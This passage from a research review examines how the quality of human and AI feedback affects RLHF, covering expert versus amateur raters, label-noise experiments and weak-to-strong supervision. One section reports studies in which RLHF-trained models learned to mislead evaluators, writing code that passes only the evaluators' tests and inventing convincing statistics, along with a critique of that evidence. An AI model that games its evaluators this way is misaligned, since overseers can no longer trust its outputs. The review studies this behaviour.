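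On the other 40 sentences, where one expert disagreed with the other two, the crowdworkers were divided too. Their most common answer matched the published one 23 times, or 58%. A single expert would match it 67% of the time on average, because two of the three experts were always in the majority. The crowd as a whole therefore came close to an individual expert, and its disagreements showed which sentences were unclear.

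This is probably because the sentence itself contained the answer, so raters had to read carefully but didn't have to know whether the claim was true. In GPQA, the difficulty came entirely from knowledge the amateurs lacked. The same amateur could therefore be good at judging whether a summary matches its source but poor at judging whether the source is right.

### Writers and readers prefer different prose

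The clearest evidence that amateurs can have the opposite preference to experts comes from literary writing. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, recruited 28 writers from leading American creative writing programmes. The writers and AI models imitated 50 well-known authors in passages of up to 450 words. The writers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared human and AI passages without knowing which was which, and no writer judged their own passages.

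The AI passages came in two versions. For the first, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions and sample excerpts as the human writers. For the second, the researchers trained separate copies of GPT-4o on the complete works of 30 of the authors. The study therefore varied both the models' ability and the raters' expertise, although it didn't train any model on the ratings.

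The study reports odds ratios, which convert to the following shares of comparisons in which each group chose the AI passage:

| Question and AI version | Trained writers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Better written, instructions only | 27% | 57% |
| Better written, trained on the author's works | 58% | 70% |
| Closer to the author's style, instructions only | 29% | 51% |
| Closer to the author's style, trained on the author's works | 74% | 80% |

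When the models were given only instructions, the trained writers thought the human passages were better written by a wide margin, while general readers tended to prefer the AI passages. The general readers also agreed with each other much less about writing quality. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.08 and the trained writers scored 0.41.

Collecting more votes would only make the majority of general readers favor the AI passages more often. If each reader had the same 57% chance of choosing the AI passage in every pair, a majority of 101 readers would choose it more than 90% of the time. Measured against the trained writers' verdicts, the general readers' choices contain a systematic error as well as a large random error.

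The readers' explanations suggest a reason for this tendency. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) analysed the reasons that the same 28 writers and 131 lay judges gave. Lay judges tended to reward passages that flowed well and were easy to follow. Writers paid more attention to the narrator's voice, the characters' inner lives and the use of particular images, and they more often pointed to specific lines. One lay judge complained about unbearably long sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who is known for writing long sentences.

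The writers also reacted to habits that general readers mostly overlooked. Chakrabarty and colleagues ran the passages through software that estimates whether a text is machine-written. In the version with only instructions, trained writers were much less likely to choose passages with higher scores. Clichés accounted for about 16% of this relationship. General readers' choices were far less strongly related to the score.

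Once the models had trained on an author's works, the writers preferred the AI passages too, still without knowing where they came from. This makes it less likely that they had earlier favoured the human passages only because people with the same training wrote them. Using the majority verdict on each pair, Chakrabarty and Dhillon found that the difference between the two groups on writing quality fell from 39 percentage points to 7, which was no longer statistically significant. The larger 2025 dataset, which counts every individual judgement, still shows a significant difference, with general readers favouring the AI passages more.

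Expertise therefore made a big difference while the model had faults that only experts noticed, and a much smaller one after those faults had gone. The improved passages may have been better than the human ones, as both groups judged, or they may have had weaknesses that even the trained writers couldn't see. The study had no raters more expert than the trained writers to settle the question, and short passages give raters little chance to notice problems of plot or structure.

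General readers also became more favourable when the model improved, from 57% to 70%. Their feedback might therefore have rewarded the better version of the model over the worse one, although neither group compared the two directly. But amateur feedback could do harm in the earlier comparison, where it would have taught a model that its clichéd prose was already better than the work of trained writers.

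### Experts who disagree with each other

Studies like these need a gold judgement, which researchers often get from experts, but this is harder to justify when the experts disagree. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) examined this problem in mental health. Four models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet, wrote 360 replies to invented messages from people with problems such as suicidal thoughts, delusions or an eating disorder. Three certified psychiatrists rated every reply from 1 to 5 on eight factors, after spending 90 minutes together discussing the scales and practising on other replies.

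The raters still agreed poorly. Jafari and colleagues measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the replies. Researchers usually call anything below 0.40 poor. The correlation was 0.269 for all factors together, and ranged from 0.087, for how clearly a reply explained the limits of an AI's role, to 0.295, for active listening.

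Averaging the three psychiatrists' ratings raised this to 0.525. By the same arithmetic, averaging the ratings of about nine psychiatrists would reach 0.75, the usual threshold for excellent. Jafari and colleagues doubt that averaging is a solution, because the psychiatrists applied different standards and the average might match nobody's view of good care.

In interviews, the psychiatrists gave coherent reasons for their ratings:

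- Psychiatrist A asked first whether a reply could hurt someone. Replies that avoided harm generally did well, even if they were of limited therapeutic use.
- Psychiatrist B cared most about whether the person would go on to seek help. A safe reply could still fail if it was so cold that the person closed the chat.
- Psychiatrist C emphasised the user's culture and circumstances. Since the AI couldn't know these, C wanted it to say explicitly that it was an AI and not a professional.

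They also described limits that would apply to any expert. They saw only one reply, had to imagine the person receiving it, and couldn't know what happened to that person months later. Psychiatrist B said there is no objective test, like a blood test, for whether a response is good.

Raters disagreed more about some of the most dangerous subjects. The ratings deviated from their average by about 0.60 points for replies that might support suicidal thoughts or reinforce hallucinations, compared with 0.46 for replies about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). The difference between the suicide and ADHD replies was statistically significant but small on a five-point scale.

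These results are strong evidence against treating one psychiatrist's score as the truth, but weaker evidence against training on psychiatrists' comparisons. The intraclass correlation that Jafari and colleagues used is lower when one rater is uniformly stricter than another, but uniform strictness doesn't affect which of two answers a rater chooses.

Psychiatrist C gave 92% of replies a 2 for explaining the limits of an AI's role. If C had compared randomly chosen pairs by these scores, about 85% would have been ties at 2. In most comparisons, the other psychiatrists would therefore have decided the result, and C's strict standard would not have reversed it.

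*Crowdsourcing Relative Rankings of Multi-Word Expressions* (2022) found a similar contrast in language teaching. Experts seldom agreed on the exact proficiency level at which learners should know an expression, but when they ranked expressions against one another, the rankings by two of the experts had correlations between 0.77 and 0.86.

Asking the psychiatrists to compare replies would not have removed all their disagreement. A and B would still have disagreed over whether a warm reply was better than a more cautious one. The psychiatrists also differed in how closely their scores for empathy matched their scores for explaining the AI's limits, with a correlation of 0.90 for B, 0.40 for A and 0.05 for C.

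C gave the replies high scores on the two harm factors. The rubric gives a 5 to the safest replies, so C apparently thought them very safe but inadequate in other ways. Jafari and colleagues' interpretation is therefore doubtful. They take the high scores to mean that C saw more danger in the replies, which would fit a consistently severe outlook.

The study had only three psychiatrists, all trained in the United States. Each psychiatrist rated each reply only once, so some of their apparent disagreement could be inconsistency in an individual's ratings. The study also had no lay raters, so it is not evidence that amateurs would have done as well.

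### When the public's view is the right standard

Calling the general readers' preference for AI prose an error assumes that the trained writers were right. Coyne (2026) argues in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that whether experts should set the standard depends on which of three purposes a developer has for collecting people's ratings.

Under "extension", raters apply the developer's preferences to cases the developer has no time to decide. The best rater is one who judges as the developer would, and the developer can overrule any rating it dislikes. Coyne classifies InstructGPT as extension because its creators wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences.

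When ratings serve as "evidence", they help the developer find something out. If the developer wants to establish a fact, such as whether a dose is correct, it should choose raters who know the subject and may exclude those who don't. If it wants to learn what a community thinks, such as whether a phrase is offensive, it should usually choose a representative sample. For that purpose, a panel of specialists could be a worse source than the public, however well they understood language.

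Under "authority", raters have a right to help decide how the model behaves because they represent the people it affects. Coyne's example is whether a model should take a position on who won the 2020 American election or decline to answer. He accepts that there is a fact about who won, but thinks this decision needs democratic input. On this view, raters should be a random, representative group.

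The purpose of the ratings also determines whether agreement is a useful check. Raters should agree if they are all estimating the same fact or applying the same company policy. Raters who represent a varied public don't have to agree, and removing the dissenters would make the group less representative. The agreement of 0.08 among general readers is a serious defect if they are meant to detect good literary technique, but it may only reflect varied tastes if they are meant to show what the public enjoys.

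Whether amateurs make systematic errors about prose depends on the same choice. General readers are the better evidence for a company that wants to sell stories to a wide audience, and trained writers are an unusual minority. If the company wants to imitate a particular author, raters can compare the output with the original, and trained readers have a stronger claim to be right. Agreement on style was 0.58 among trained writers and 0.10 among general readers. For a chatbot's tone, Coyne would mostly let the developer decide.

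There is no such choice for the medicines question at the start of this report. Whether two drugs are safe together doesn't depend on what most people believe, so an amateur who prefers the wrong answer is mistaken.

Coyne recommends dividing the ratings by subject and using different people for each. For a medical answer, pharmacists could check the dose, a sample of the public could judge whether the wording was offensive, and the developer could decide the tone. Experts would then not have to judge matters on which they have no special authority.

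The psychiatrists' ratings suggest that asking separate questions isn't enough to produce agreement about facts. They rated correctness separately from empathy and the other factors, and their agreement on it was still only 0.204. Their scores for the severity and likelihood of harm had a correlation of 0.91, so they may have been recording one overall impression in answer to several questions. Coyne's proposal might prevent this by giving each question its own raters and instructions, whereas each psychiatrist answered all eight questions.

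## Training experiments that change the quality of the feedback

When two groups of raters disagree about a set of answers, training on either group's choices may still produce much the same model if the reward model averages out the difference. But the main model may instead learn to exploit the difference. To find out which happens, researchers have trained models on feedback of differing quality and scored the results against a better standard. Most researchers simulate the raters, which lets them set exactly how bad the feedback is but forces them to guess what kind of mistakes people make.

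### Flipping a known share of the labels

In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) degraded preference data by swapping the winner and loser in some of the pairs. They tested two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and replying helpfully in a conversation. To get a reference label for every pair, they trained an 11-billion-parameter reward model on human preferences and treated its scores as correct. A 770-million-parameter language model then wrote eight answers to each prompt, which made four pairs. A simulated rater labelled the pairs at error rates from 5% to 50%, and the researchers trained the smaller model on those labels. They measured the win rate, the share of new prompts on which the reward model scored the trained model's answer above the untrained model's.

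When fewer than 30% of the labels were wrong, raising the error rate by 10 percentage points lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped when 45% of the labels were wrong, but was slightly harmful at 50%, where the labels were random. This roughly matches what the theory of random error predicts for a fixed number of labels, because the number needed rises steeply as accuracy approaches 50%.

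Real preference data seems to lie near the point where the curve steepens. Gao and colleagues collected published error rates and found most of them between 20% and 40%, including 19% to 37% for crowdworkers on MT-Bench. Reducing the error rate by a few points therefore helps a developer much more when raters are close to guessing than when they are already good.

Gao and colleagues also compared three kinds of noise. In the first, every pair had the same chance of a wrong label. The other two put more of the errors on pairs of similar quality, either by making the choice more random as the two scores got closer or by adding a random amount to each score before comparing them. At the same overall error rate, all three did about the same harm, and the researchers concluded that the rate matters rather than the type. That conclusion is too broad, because all three kinds are random error. At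 every error rate below 50%, each simulated rater was more likely to be right than wrong on any given pair, so the comparison did not cover systematic error.

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) came closer to testing systematic error by choosing which pairs to flip. Wu trained reward models on about 160,000 comparisons from a public Anthropic dataset of chatbot replies. In one condition, Wu flipped the 30% of pairs with the largest difference in score between the two replies, and in another the 30% with the smallest. The table shows how often the smaller of Wu's two reward models, with 86 million parameters, disagreed with a model trained on the original labels about which reply was better.

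| Labels flipped | Preferences reversed |
|---|---|
| 10% at random | 11% |
| 30% at random | 20% |
| 30%, the clearest pairs | 23% |
| 30%, the closest pairs | 40% |
| 50% at random | 44% |

Flipping the labels on the closest pairs did nearly as much damage as assigning every label at random. The larger reward model, with 2 billion parameters, showed the same pattern.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. In Wu's experiment, every label on the closest pairs was wrong, whereas Gao and colleagues' simulated raters could do no worse than guess at random. Guessing on the closest 30% of pairs would make only 15% of all labels wrong, and those errors would have no consistent pattern for a model to learn. An amateur who can't tell which of two good medical answers is better resembles the simulated raters if they pick at random, but produces labels more like Wu's if they reliably pick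 the more confident-sounding answer.

#### A reward model can deteriorate without an obvious sign

Wu also measured how quickly randomly flipped labels weaken a reward model. Flipping 10% of the labels lowered its accuracy on new pairs, the usual check, by only 0.9 percentage points, which few developers would notice. The average difference between the scores of the preferred and rejected replies fell much faster. For the smaller reward model, it halved when about 16% of the labels were wrong, and for the larger one, when about 33% were.

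The Bradley-Terry formula predicts most of what Wu treats as a loss of half the reward signal, even for a reward model that still ranks every answer correctly. If raters choose the better of two answers 90% of the time, the fitted scores differ by ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. Flipping 20% of the labels lowers that share to 74% and the difference to about 1.05, but the better answer still scores higher.

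Wu ran a more telling test of whether the reward models could still pick good answers. For each of 200 prompts, Wu generated 64 answers, used each reward model to choose the best from a growing number of them, and scored the choice with the reward model trained on the original labels. The more labels Wu had flipped, the less the scores improved. With 50% of the labels flipped, the chosen answers scored no better than random ones.

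The spoiled reward models' own scores for their choices kept rising as the number of candidates grew, even though the gold score stayed flat. The models' scores could not have fallen, because the highest of 64 scores can't be lower than the highest of the first eight. A developer who watches only those scores will therefore see apparent progress whether or not the choices are improving. This resembles over-optimisation but is milder, because in full over-optimisation the gold score falls.

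Random mistakes by raters can also become systematic mistakes by the reward model. The correlation between a reply's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 when 30% of them were flipped. Wu attributes this to the reward model relying more on surface features when it has a weaker signal to learn from. If so, buying more labels would also reduce this bias, but a developer with a fixed budget gets a model that favours long answers even though no rater made that mistake.

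Wu's experiment with human raters gives a rough idea of how many labels are wrong in practice. Fifty paid participants compared replies from the same dataset and agreed with its existing labels only 56% of the time. If the participants and the original raters were equally accurate and erred independently, each group would have been right about 67% of the time, and about a third of the labels would be wrong. That is close to the share of wrong labels that halved the score difference in the larger reward model.

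After some of the choices, Wu's website showed participants the reply they had rejected, described it as the one they had chosen, and asked them to justify it. Participants did not object in 91% of 200 trials. One had picked a reply explaining that people came to associate the planet Venus with the Devil. When shown the other reply, which called Lucifer a planet, the participant praised it as specific and accurate. This suggests that participants had little reason for many of their choices. The 91% is not an error rate for labels, because the website had already recorded the real choices.

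Such faults can go unnoticed for a long time. Wu cites a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset. The bug was found only when someone inspected the data by hand, months after its release, and correcting it changed the preferred answer in nearly half of all examples.

#### How flipped labels differ from amateurs' mistakes

These experiments flip labels at random, whereas an amateur's mistakes usually have a cause that the model can detect in the text, such as a confident tone. The experiments therefore probably understate the harm that amateurs do at a given error rate. They also flip at most 50% of the labels. In the comparison of literary prose, general readers tended to prefer AI passages that trained writers rejected, so by the writers' standard, general readers could mislabel more than half of such pairs.

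In both studies, the gold judgement came from a reward model trained on ordinary human preferences, so any bias that all those people shared would count as correct. Both studies varied only the quality of the feedback, not the supervisor gap, and used models that are very small by current standards.

Gao and colleagues found that filtering comparisons by confidence, which takes little effort, improved training under some kinds of random noise. A stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model didn't help and sometimes made the result worse. Filtering suits raters who hesitate when they don't know, but it would do little about an amateur who is sure that the wrong dose is right.

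### Teachers who specialise

Experts are usually experts in something narrow. Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, simulated four teachers, each reliable in a different range of situations, and used their comparisons to train programs for two standard control tasks. One was to balance a pole on a moving cart and the other to make a two-legged figure walk. The teachers' choices followed the Bradley-Terry formula with one added term, *β*:

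P(1 preferred to 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−β(r₁ − r₂))

Here *r* is the true score of each behaviour and *β* is the teacher's reliability on that comparison. A teacher with *β* = 0 chooses at random, and one with a large *β* almost always picks the better behaviour. Each teacher's *β* was highest at the centre of a speciality and declined outside it.

The training method, a leading one at the time, treated all the teachers as interchangeable. When it sent each comparison to a random teacher, the final scores averaged 396 for balancing and 259 for walking. Sending each comparison to the teacher most reliable on it raised the averages to 756 for balancing and 890 for walking. The improvement in walking is far too large to be luck. The improvement in balancing might be luck, because those scores varied so much between runs and there were only five runs of each kind.

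No teacher was reliable on some comparisons because no single speciality covered them. Similarly, a pharmacist and a tax adviser could each understand only half of a comparison between two answers about medical expenses, if one answer was strong on the medicine and the other on the tax rules. Daniels-Koch and Freedman tried to avoid such cases by asking mostly about pairs of similar behaviours, which a single speciality is more likely to cover. That raised the average for walking to 950 but lowered it for balancing to 580, possibly because the program learns little from very similar pairs. Favouring similar pairs on which the reward models in an ensemble disagreed gave averages of 939 for walking and 794 for balancing.

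These gains depend on knowing each teacher's *β* for every comparison, which no developer does. Daniels-Koch and Freedman suggest estimating it from how much a teacher's answers vary on similar questions, though their first attempts indicated that this would be hard. Variation could at best reveal guessing, because a teacher with a fixed misconception answers consistently. Li and Cai's proof that disagreement alone isn't enough to tell which supervisor to trust applies here too. Li and Cai's alternative, having experts label a small sample to check the other supervisors, would catch the misconception if it came up in the sample.

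The simulated teachers were also never less accurate than a coin toss. The experiment therefore measures how much a developer loses by pooling specialists' feedback carelessly when none of them is systematically wrong. Even then, the loss on the walking task was more than two-thirds of the achievable score. The experiment varied the reliability of the feedback but didn't measure how well the teachers could do the tasks themselves, so we can't tell how large the gap in ability was between the teachers and the model.

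### Feedback that rewards persuasion

A simulated rater who errs by chance gives a model nothing to exploit. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether a standard training process would teach models to win approval for wrong answers. They used two tasks with known correct answers:

- A model with 7 billion parameters chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and argued for its choice. Several readers without a time limit had established the correct answer.
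- Another model of the same size wrote programs to solve coding puzzles. A program counted as correct if it passed every test for its puzzle, of which there were 34 on average.

The training rewards came from weaker sources. For the reading task, one reward model was trained on people's verdicts on arguments about such passages, and another on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare chatbots. For programming, the model was rewarded if its program passed the two easiest tests. A pilot study had shown that people check a program with two or three simple tests of their own, and this reward matched human verdicts more closely than full correctness did.

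Human evaluators then judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which was which. The 35 readers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to judge each answer, and the 10 students had ten minutes to judge each program. The researchers used these verdicts to test whether outputs that scored well on the flawed reward would also mislead people, and did not use them in training.

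| Training reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

People approved of the models more in all three cases, but the models' true accuracy hardly changed. In the first row, the evaluators ended up wrong more than half the time. At that error rate, more feedback would make a model worse. However, Wen and colleagues counted "not sure" as a rejection, so some of those errors may be cases where evaluators were unsure about a correct answer.

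The evaluators spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model, 558 seconds against 540, and wrote slightly more tests, so they had not simply put in less effort. The trained model's faulty programs were harder to read and lacked the mistakes that people look for first. One passed every test that the evaluators wrote but only 27% of the full set. The original model's attempt at the same puzzle passed 58% of the full set but failed the evaluators' first test. In the reading task, the trained model invented more convincing evidence, including statistics.

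Wen and colleagues repeated the training with true correctness as the reward. Accuracy then rose, and the evaluators approved far fewer wrong outputs than after training on the flawed rewards. Only the quality of the feedback changed, not the model or the training method, so this is good evidence that the flawed rewards caused the problem.

#### The failed replication

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later seriously criticised how the researchers set up the rewards. They examined the code and found that the model in the reading task usually saw only the first few hundred tokens of the passage. GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened passages didn't contain enough information to determine the answer. The reward models saw none of the passage. The model therefore usually couldn't find out which answer was correct,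 and the reward models couldn't have recognised it, so training could improve little except how convincing the model sounded.

Chandna and colleagues first reproduced the original pattern, in which the reward rose as accuracy fell slightly. Their trained models answered with the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question. They then switched to a newer model, had it reason before answering, and gave the full passage to both the model and the reward model based on Chatbot Arena votes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it fell from about 52% to about 50%.

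When the researchers restored the shortened passages but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance. But it didn't fall as the reward rose, so the newer model or the added reasoning also affected the original result. They had too little computing power to separate the effects of these two changes.

This replication covers one of the three settings, and Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluation. They found milder faults in the programming task, where the length limit cut off about a third of the puzzles and kept the model's programs short, which may have encouraged dense code. In *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, they write that they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the programming result. The programming result is therefore the strongest remaining part of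 the original evidence.

Wen's team replied in the same post that withholding the passage models supervision realistically, because people with limited time can't check a long source for every answer. They also pointed out that common training software shortens its inputs, but accepted that leading AI companies may be able to avoid this.

The reply is partly right. An amateur judging a specialist's answer is in a similar position to a reward model that hasn't seen the passage. But the specialist knows the subject, whereas the model in the original experiment had hardly seen the passage either, so it had almost no advantage over its supervisor. A fair test of amateur supervision would give the model the full passage and withhold it from the supervisor. Neither team ran that experiment, which would show whether a model that can find the right answer still learns to argue for the wrong one.

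Chandna and colleagues dispute the size of the effect reported in the original study. They accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say that this has already happened in products trained on users' reactions. The original study also didn't vary the evaluators' ability, as Wen and colleagues acknowledge, so it can't show whether more expert evaluators, or the same people with an hour for each answer, would have been misled less by the trained models.

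### A weak grader, an expert grader and the steps between them

Ye and Benton compare expert and weak supervisors most directly, using AI models for both. In one setting, Qwen3-8B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, learned to write short stories of about 1,000 words, and Anthropic's much larger Claude Opus 4.1 was the expert. In the other, Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5 learned to plan experiments in AI alignment research, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the expert. The weak grader in each setting was a copy of the small model being trained.

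The researchers first trained each small model directly on the expert's scores. This raised the expert's score for its work by 39 points out of 100 for stories and 18 for research plans, and they treated these gains as the ceiling. Their version of PGR measures progress from the small model's starting point, while the original formula measures it from the supervisor's score. A PGR of 0 here means that training did not improve the model.

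Training on the weak grader recovered 8% of the gap for stories (about 3 points) and 39% for research plans (about 7 points). Quality by the expert's standard rose at first, then fell within a few hundred training steps while the weak grader's scores continued to improve, which is over-optimisation. The cause was errors in the grader's scores that the small model could learn, not a shortage of labels, since the grader could score as many outputs as training required.

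Even the 8% and 39% figures are optimistic, because Ye and Benton had the expert check the model every 50 to 100 steps and reported the result from just before quality began to fall. A developer with no expert to consult wouldn't know when to stop training.

#### The loop with expert critiques

Their most successful method uses the expert to teach the weak grader, which then does nearly all the scoring:

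1. The small model writes some outputs, and the expert writes a critique of each one and gives it a score.
2. The grader trains on these critiques and scores until it can imitate the expert's way of grading.
3. The small model trains on the grader's scores for a fixed number of steps, between 250 and 800 depending on the version.
4. The improved model writes new outputs, and the expert critiques a fresh sample of them.
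5. The grader trains on the new critiques, and the small model continues from where it left off.

They also tried guiding the grader without changing its weights, by adding either a scoring guide based on the expert's critiques or examples of the expert's grading to its instructions.

| How the grader used the expert's feedback | Stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 8% | 39% |
| In its instructions | up to 35%, with 50 times fewer expert samples | up to 35%, with 30 times fewer |
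| By training on fewer critiques | about 80%, with up to 20 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |
| By training on more critiques | 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100% |

The multiples compare each method with having the expert score every output. Better instructions helped a lot with stories, where the weak grader had been poor, but not with research plans. In both settings, nearly all the benefit from better instructions came in the first round, while training the grader kept helping over several rounds.

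Critiques were much more useful than scores for training the grader. Ye and Benton trained another story grader on as many expert samples as the version that recovered 100%, but gave it only the scores. The small model over-optimised against it within 200 steps in every round. A grader trained on the critiques without the scores did as well as one trained on both. The experiment compared scores with critiques only for stories, but it suggests that written reasons may be the most valuable part of a human expert's work.

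The timing of the feedback also mattered. Ye and Benton took graders from three successive rounds and used each to train a fresh copy of the story model. Training with the second- or third-round grader recovered the full gap, but training with the first-round grader, which had learned only from critiques of the untrained model's stories, did not. All three graders agreed with the expert about equally well on the untrained model's stories, but the later two agreed better on stories the model wrote after several hundred steps of training.

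Theory predicts this behaviour when training favours outputs whose flaws the grader misses. The behaviour is also a reason for caution about comparisons of expert and amateur ratings, because amateurs who agree well with experts on a model's current outputs may agree much less on the outputs that their own feedback leads to. In some of the later rounds, training on a grader's scores made the stories worse even though those scores still correlated positively with the expert's.

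Ye and Benton tried showing the expert the outputs on which the weak grader's repeated scores varied most, and those on which the grader disagreed most with the expert. Neither selection produced a measurably better scoring guide or set of examples than a random sample. They tested this only for guidance in the instructions, so careful selection might still help when the grader trains on the critiques.

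#### An expert ahead of the model

The expert in these experiments was a stronger model than the one being trained, so the supervisor gap was well below zero. With the weak grader, a copy of the small model, the gap was zero. Ye and Benton deliberately chose a stronger expert because they wanted to save experts' time. Their results therefore can't show how far a model could surpass its expert, or whether critiques would keep their advantage once the expert began to miss things.

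The expert, Claude Opus, also gave the final marks. If it has a preference that a good editor would reject, that preference counts as quality in both training and testing, so the test would not reveal the error. Trained writers might agree with the instructions that told the story expert to dislike clichés and explicit philosophical musing, but no human writer checked the results. Ye and Benton also ran each method only once or twice, and training runs that differed only in their random starting point could diverge considerably.

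Even with these savings, a developer using human experts would need a lot of expert time. The version with a scoring guide used about 3,000 expert samples, which Ye and Benton describe as roughly 50 times fewer than direct training. Direct training on stories must therefore have taken about 150,000 samples, and recovering the full gap about 50,000. If a human editor needed 20 minutes to read and criticise each story, recovering the full gap would take nearly 17,000 hours. Recovering 80% of it with 20 times fewer samples than direct training would take about 2,500 hours, a little over a year for one full-time editor.

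## Experiments with AI models in the supervisor's place

In Ye and Benton's experiments, the supervisor was never less capable than the model it trained. To study supervisors much less capable than the models they train, researchers usually replace the human rater with a small AI model. An experimenter can't adjust a person's ability, but can choose a supervisor of almost any ability from existing models and widen the gap by training a larger student. Labels from a model cost very little, and the experimenter can score the result against correct answers because people have already solved the test problems. However, the findings apply to human raters only to the extent that a small model's mistakes resemble a person's.

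### Small models as supervisors of GPT-4

Burns and colleagues at OpenAI started this line of research. They used a series of models with the same general design and training text as GPT-4, whose initial training varied in computing power by a factor of about ten million. In each experiment, they trained a small model on correct answers and had it label new examples. They then trained one copy of a larger model on those labels and another copy on correct answers. The second copy's performance set the ceiling for PGR.

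The team used three kinds of task. The first was 22 standard language tests, on subjects such as ethics and common sense, which the team converted into yes-or-no questions. The second was finding the best next move in chess puzzles. The third was predicting which answers human raters had preferred, using data OpenAI had collected to train ChatGPT's reward models.

| Task | PGR with plain training on weak labels | Effect of a larger student |
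|---|---|---|
| Language tests | Over 20% even at very large gaps, often over 50% for the largest students | PGR rises |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, up to more than 40% at small gaps | PGR falls |
| Raters' preferences | About 10%, almost never over 20% | Little change |

Students outperformed their supervisors in nearly every case, but the effect of the gap between them depended on the task. In chess, students trained by the smallest supervisors scored about the same regardless of their own size. The larger students knew more chess, but training on the weak labels didn't elicit that knowledge. On the language tests, larger students learned more from the same labels. A gap that is tolerable on one task may therefore be too large on another.

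The result for raters' preferences matters most here, because reward models in RLHF are trained to predict those preferences. Burns and colleagues concluded that basic RLHF will probably scale poorly to models far beyond human ability. However, the "correct" answers in this task were the choices of OpenAI's raters, who make mistakes. A student that judged the answers better than the raters did would have scored lower for it, so the 10% may understate how good the student's judgments were. It may also overstate how well the whole process would work, because the experiment stopped at the reward model and never trained a main model to seek high scores from it.

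When the student was much more capable than the supervisor, its accuracy at predicting raters' preferences rose at first, then fell before the first pass through the data was complete, as it began to learn the supervisor's errors. Stopping training at the peak would have raised the PGR by about 5 percentage points on this task and 15 on the language tests, but finding the peak requires correct answers.

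### What a more accurate supervisor is worth

Rearranging the formula for PGR shows how much a better supervisor helps:

student's score = PGR × ceiling + (1 − PGR) × supervisor's score

If PGR stays the same when the supervisor improves, each extra point of supervisor accuracy adds 1 − PGR points to the student's accuracy. The student gains 0.2 points at a PGR of 0.8, and 0.9 points at the PGR of 0.1 that Burns and colleagues found for raters' preferences. A better supervisor therefore helps most on tasks where the student corrects few of the supervisor's errors by itself.

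*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* provides a check on this calculation. It reports results for Qwen-14B, a model with 14 billion parameters, trained on labels from the early model GPT-2 and, separately, from the more capable Qwen-1.8B. The arrows in the table show the change from the weaker supervisor to the stronger one.

| Test | Supervisor's accuracy | Student's accuracy | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|
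| SciQ (science) | 64.7% → 83.8% | 77.9% → 88.1% | 0.46 → 0.45 |
| BoolQ (reading) | 64.9% → 78.9% | 65.9% → 80.9% | 0.04 → 0.18 |
| CosmosQA (common sense) | 67.2% → 79.1% | 72.0% → 81.4% | 0.21 → 0.21 |

On SciQ, each extra point of supervisor accuracy added 0.53 points to the student's accuracy, compared with the formula's prediction of about 0.54. On CosmosQA, it added 0.78, compared with a prediction of 0.79. PGR barely changed on either test. On BoolQ, the student's accuracy rose slightly more than its supervisor's because PGR also rose.

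The same formula gives a rough limit on how far the supervisor can be below the student's ceiling. If the student must finish within 5 points of its ceiling, the largest tolerable gap between the supervisor and the ceiling is 5 / (1 − PGR), because the student falls short by (1 − PGR) times that gap. The limit is 5.6 points at a PGR of 0.1, 10 points at 0.5 and 25 points at 0.8. On SciQ, it would be about 9 points. The stronger supervisor there was 9.6 points below the ceiling, and its student narrowly missed the 5-point standard.

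In this calculation, replacing an amateur with an expert shrinks the actual gap but doesn't change the tolerable gap. The tolerable gap widens only if the expert's labels also raise PGR, as the better supervisor's did on BoolQ. These experiments can't show why PGR rose on BoolQ, because changing the supervisor changed both the gap and the accuracy of the labels. The calculation also assumes that PGR doesn't depend on the size of the gap, which is wrong for chess.

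### Does the size of the supervisor matter?

Tao and Li (2025), in *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, reported that the supervisor's capability hardly affects the quality of the student's answers. They used a public Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers had chosen the better of two chatbot replies. They trained three models of different sizes on part of this data and had each model choose between the replies in the rest. GPT-4 also chose between these replies, using only written instructions. They then trained a 1.3-billion-parameter student, OPT-1.3B, on each set of choices and scored its answers with a separate reward model.

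| Who chose between the replies | Average score of the student's answers |
|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 4.63 |
| OPT-125M (125 million parameters) | 4.84 |
| OPT-1.3B (same model as the student) | 4.78 |
| Llama-3-8B (8 billion parameters) | 4.91 |
| GPT-4 | 4.52 |

*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2026) seems to contradict this. In its experiments, students improved more when the supervisor was close to them in size. A 7-billion-parameter student gained more from a supervisor of the same size than from one with 1.5 billion parameters.

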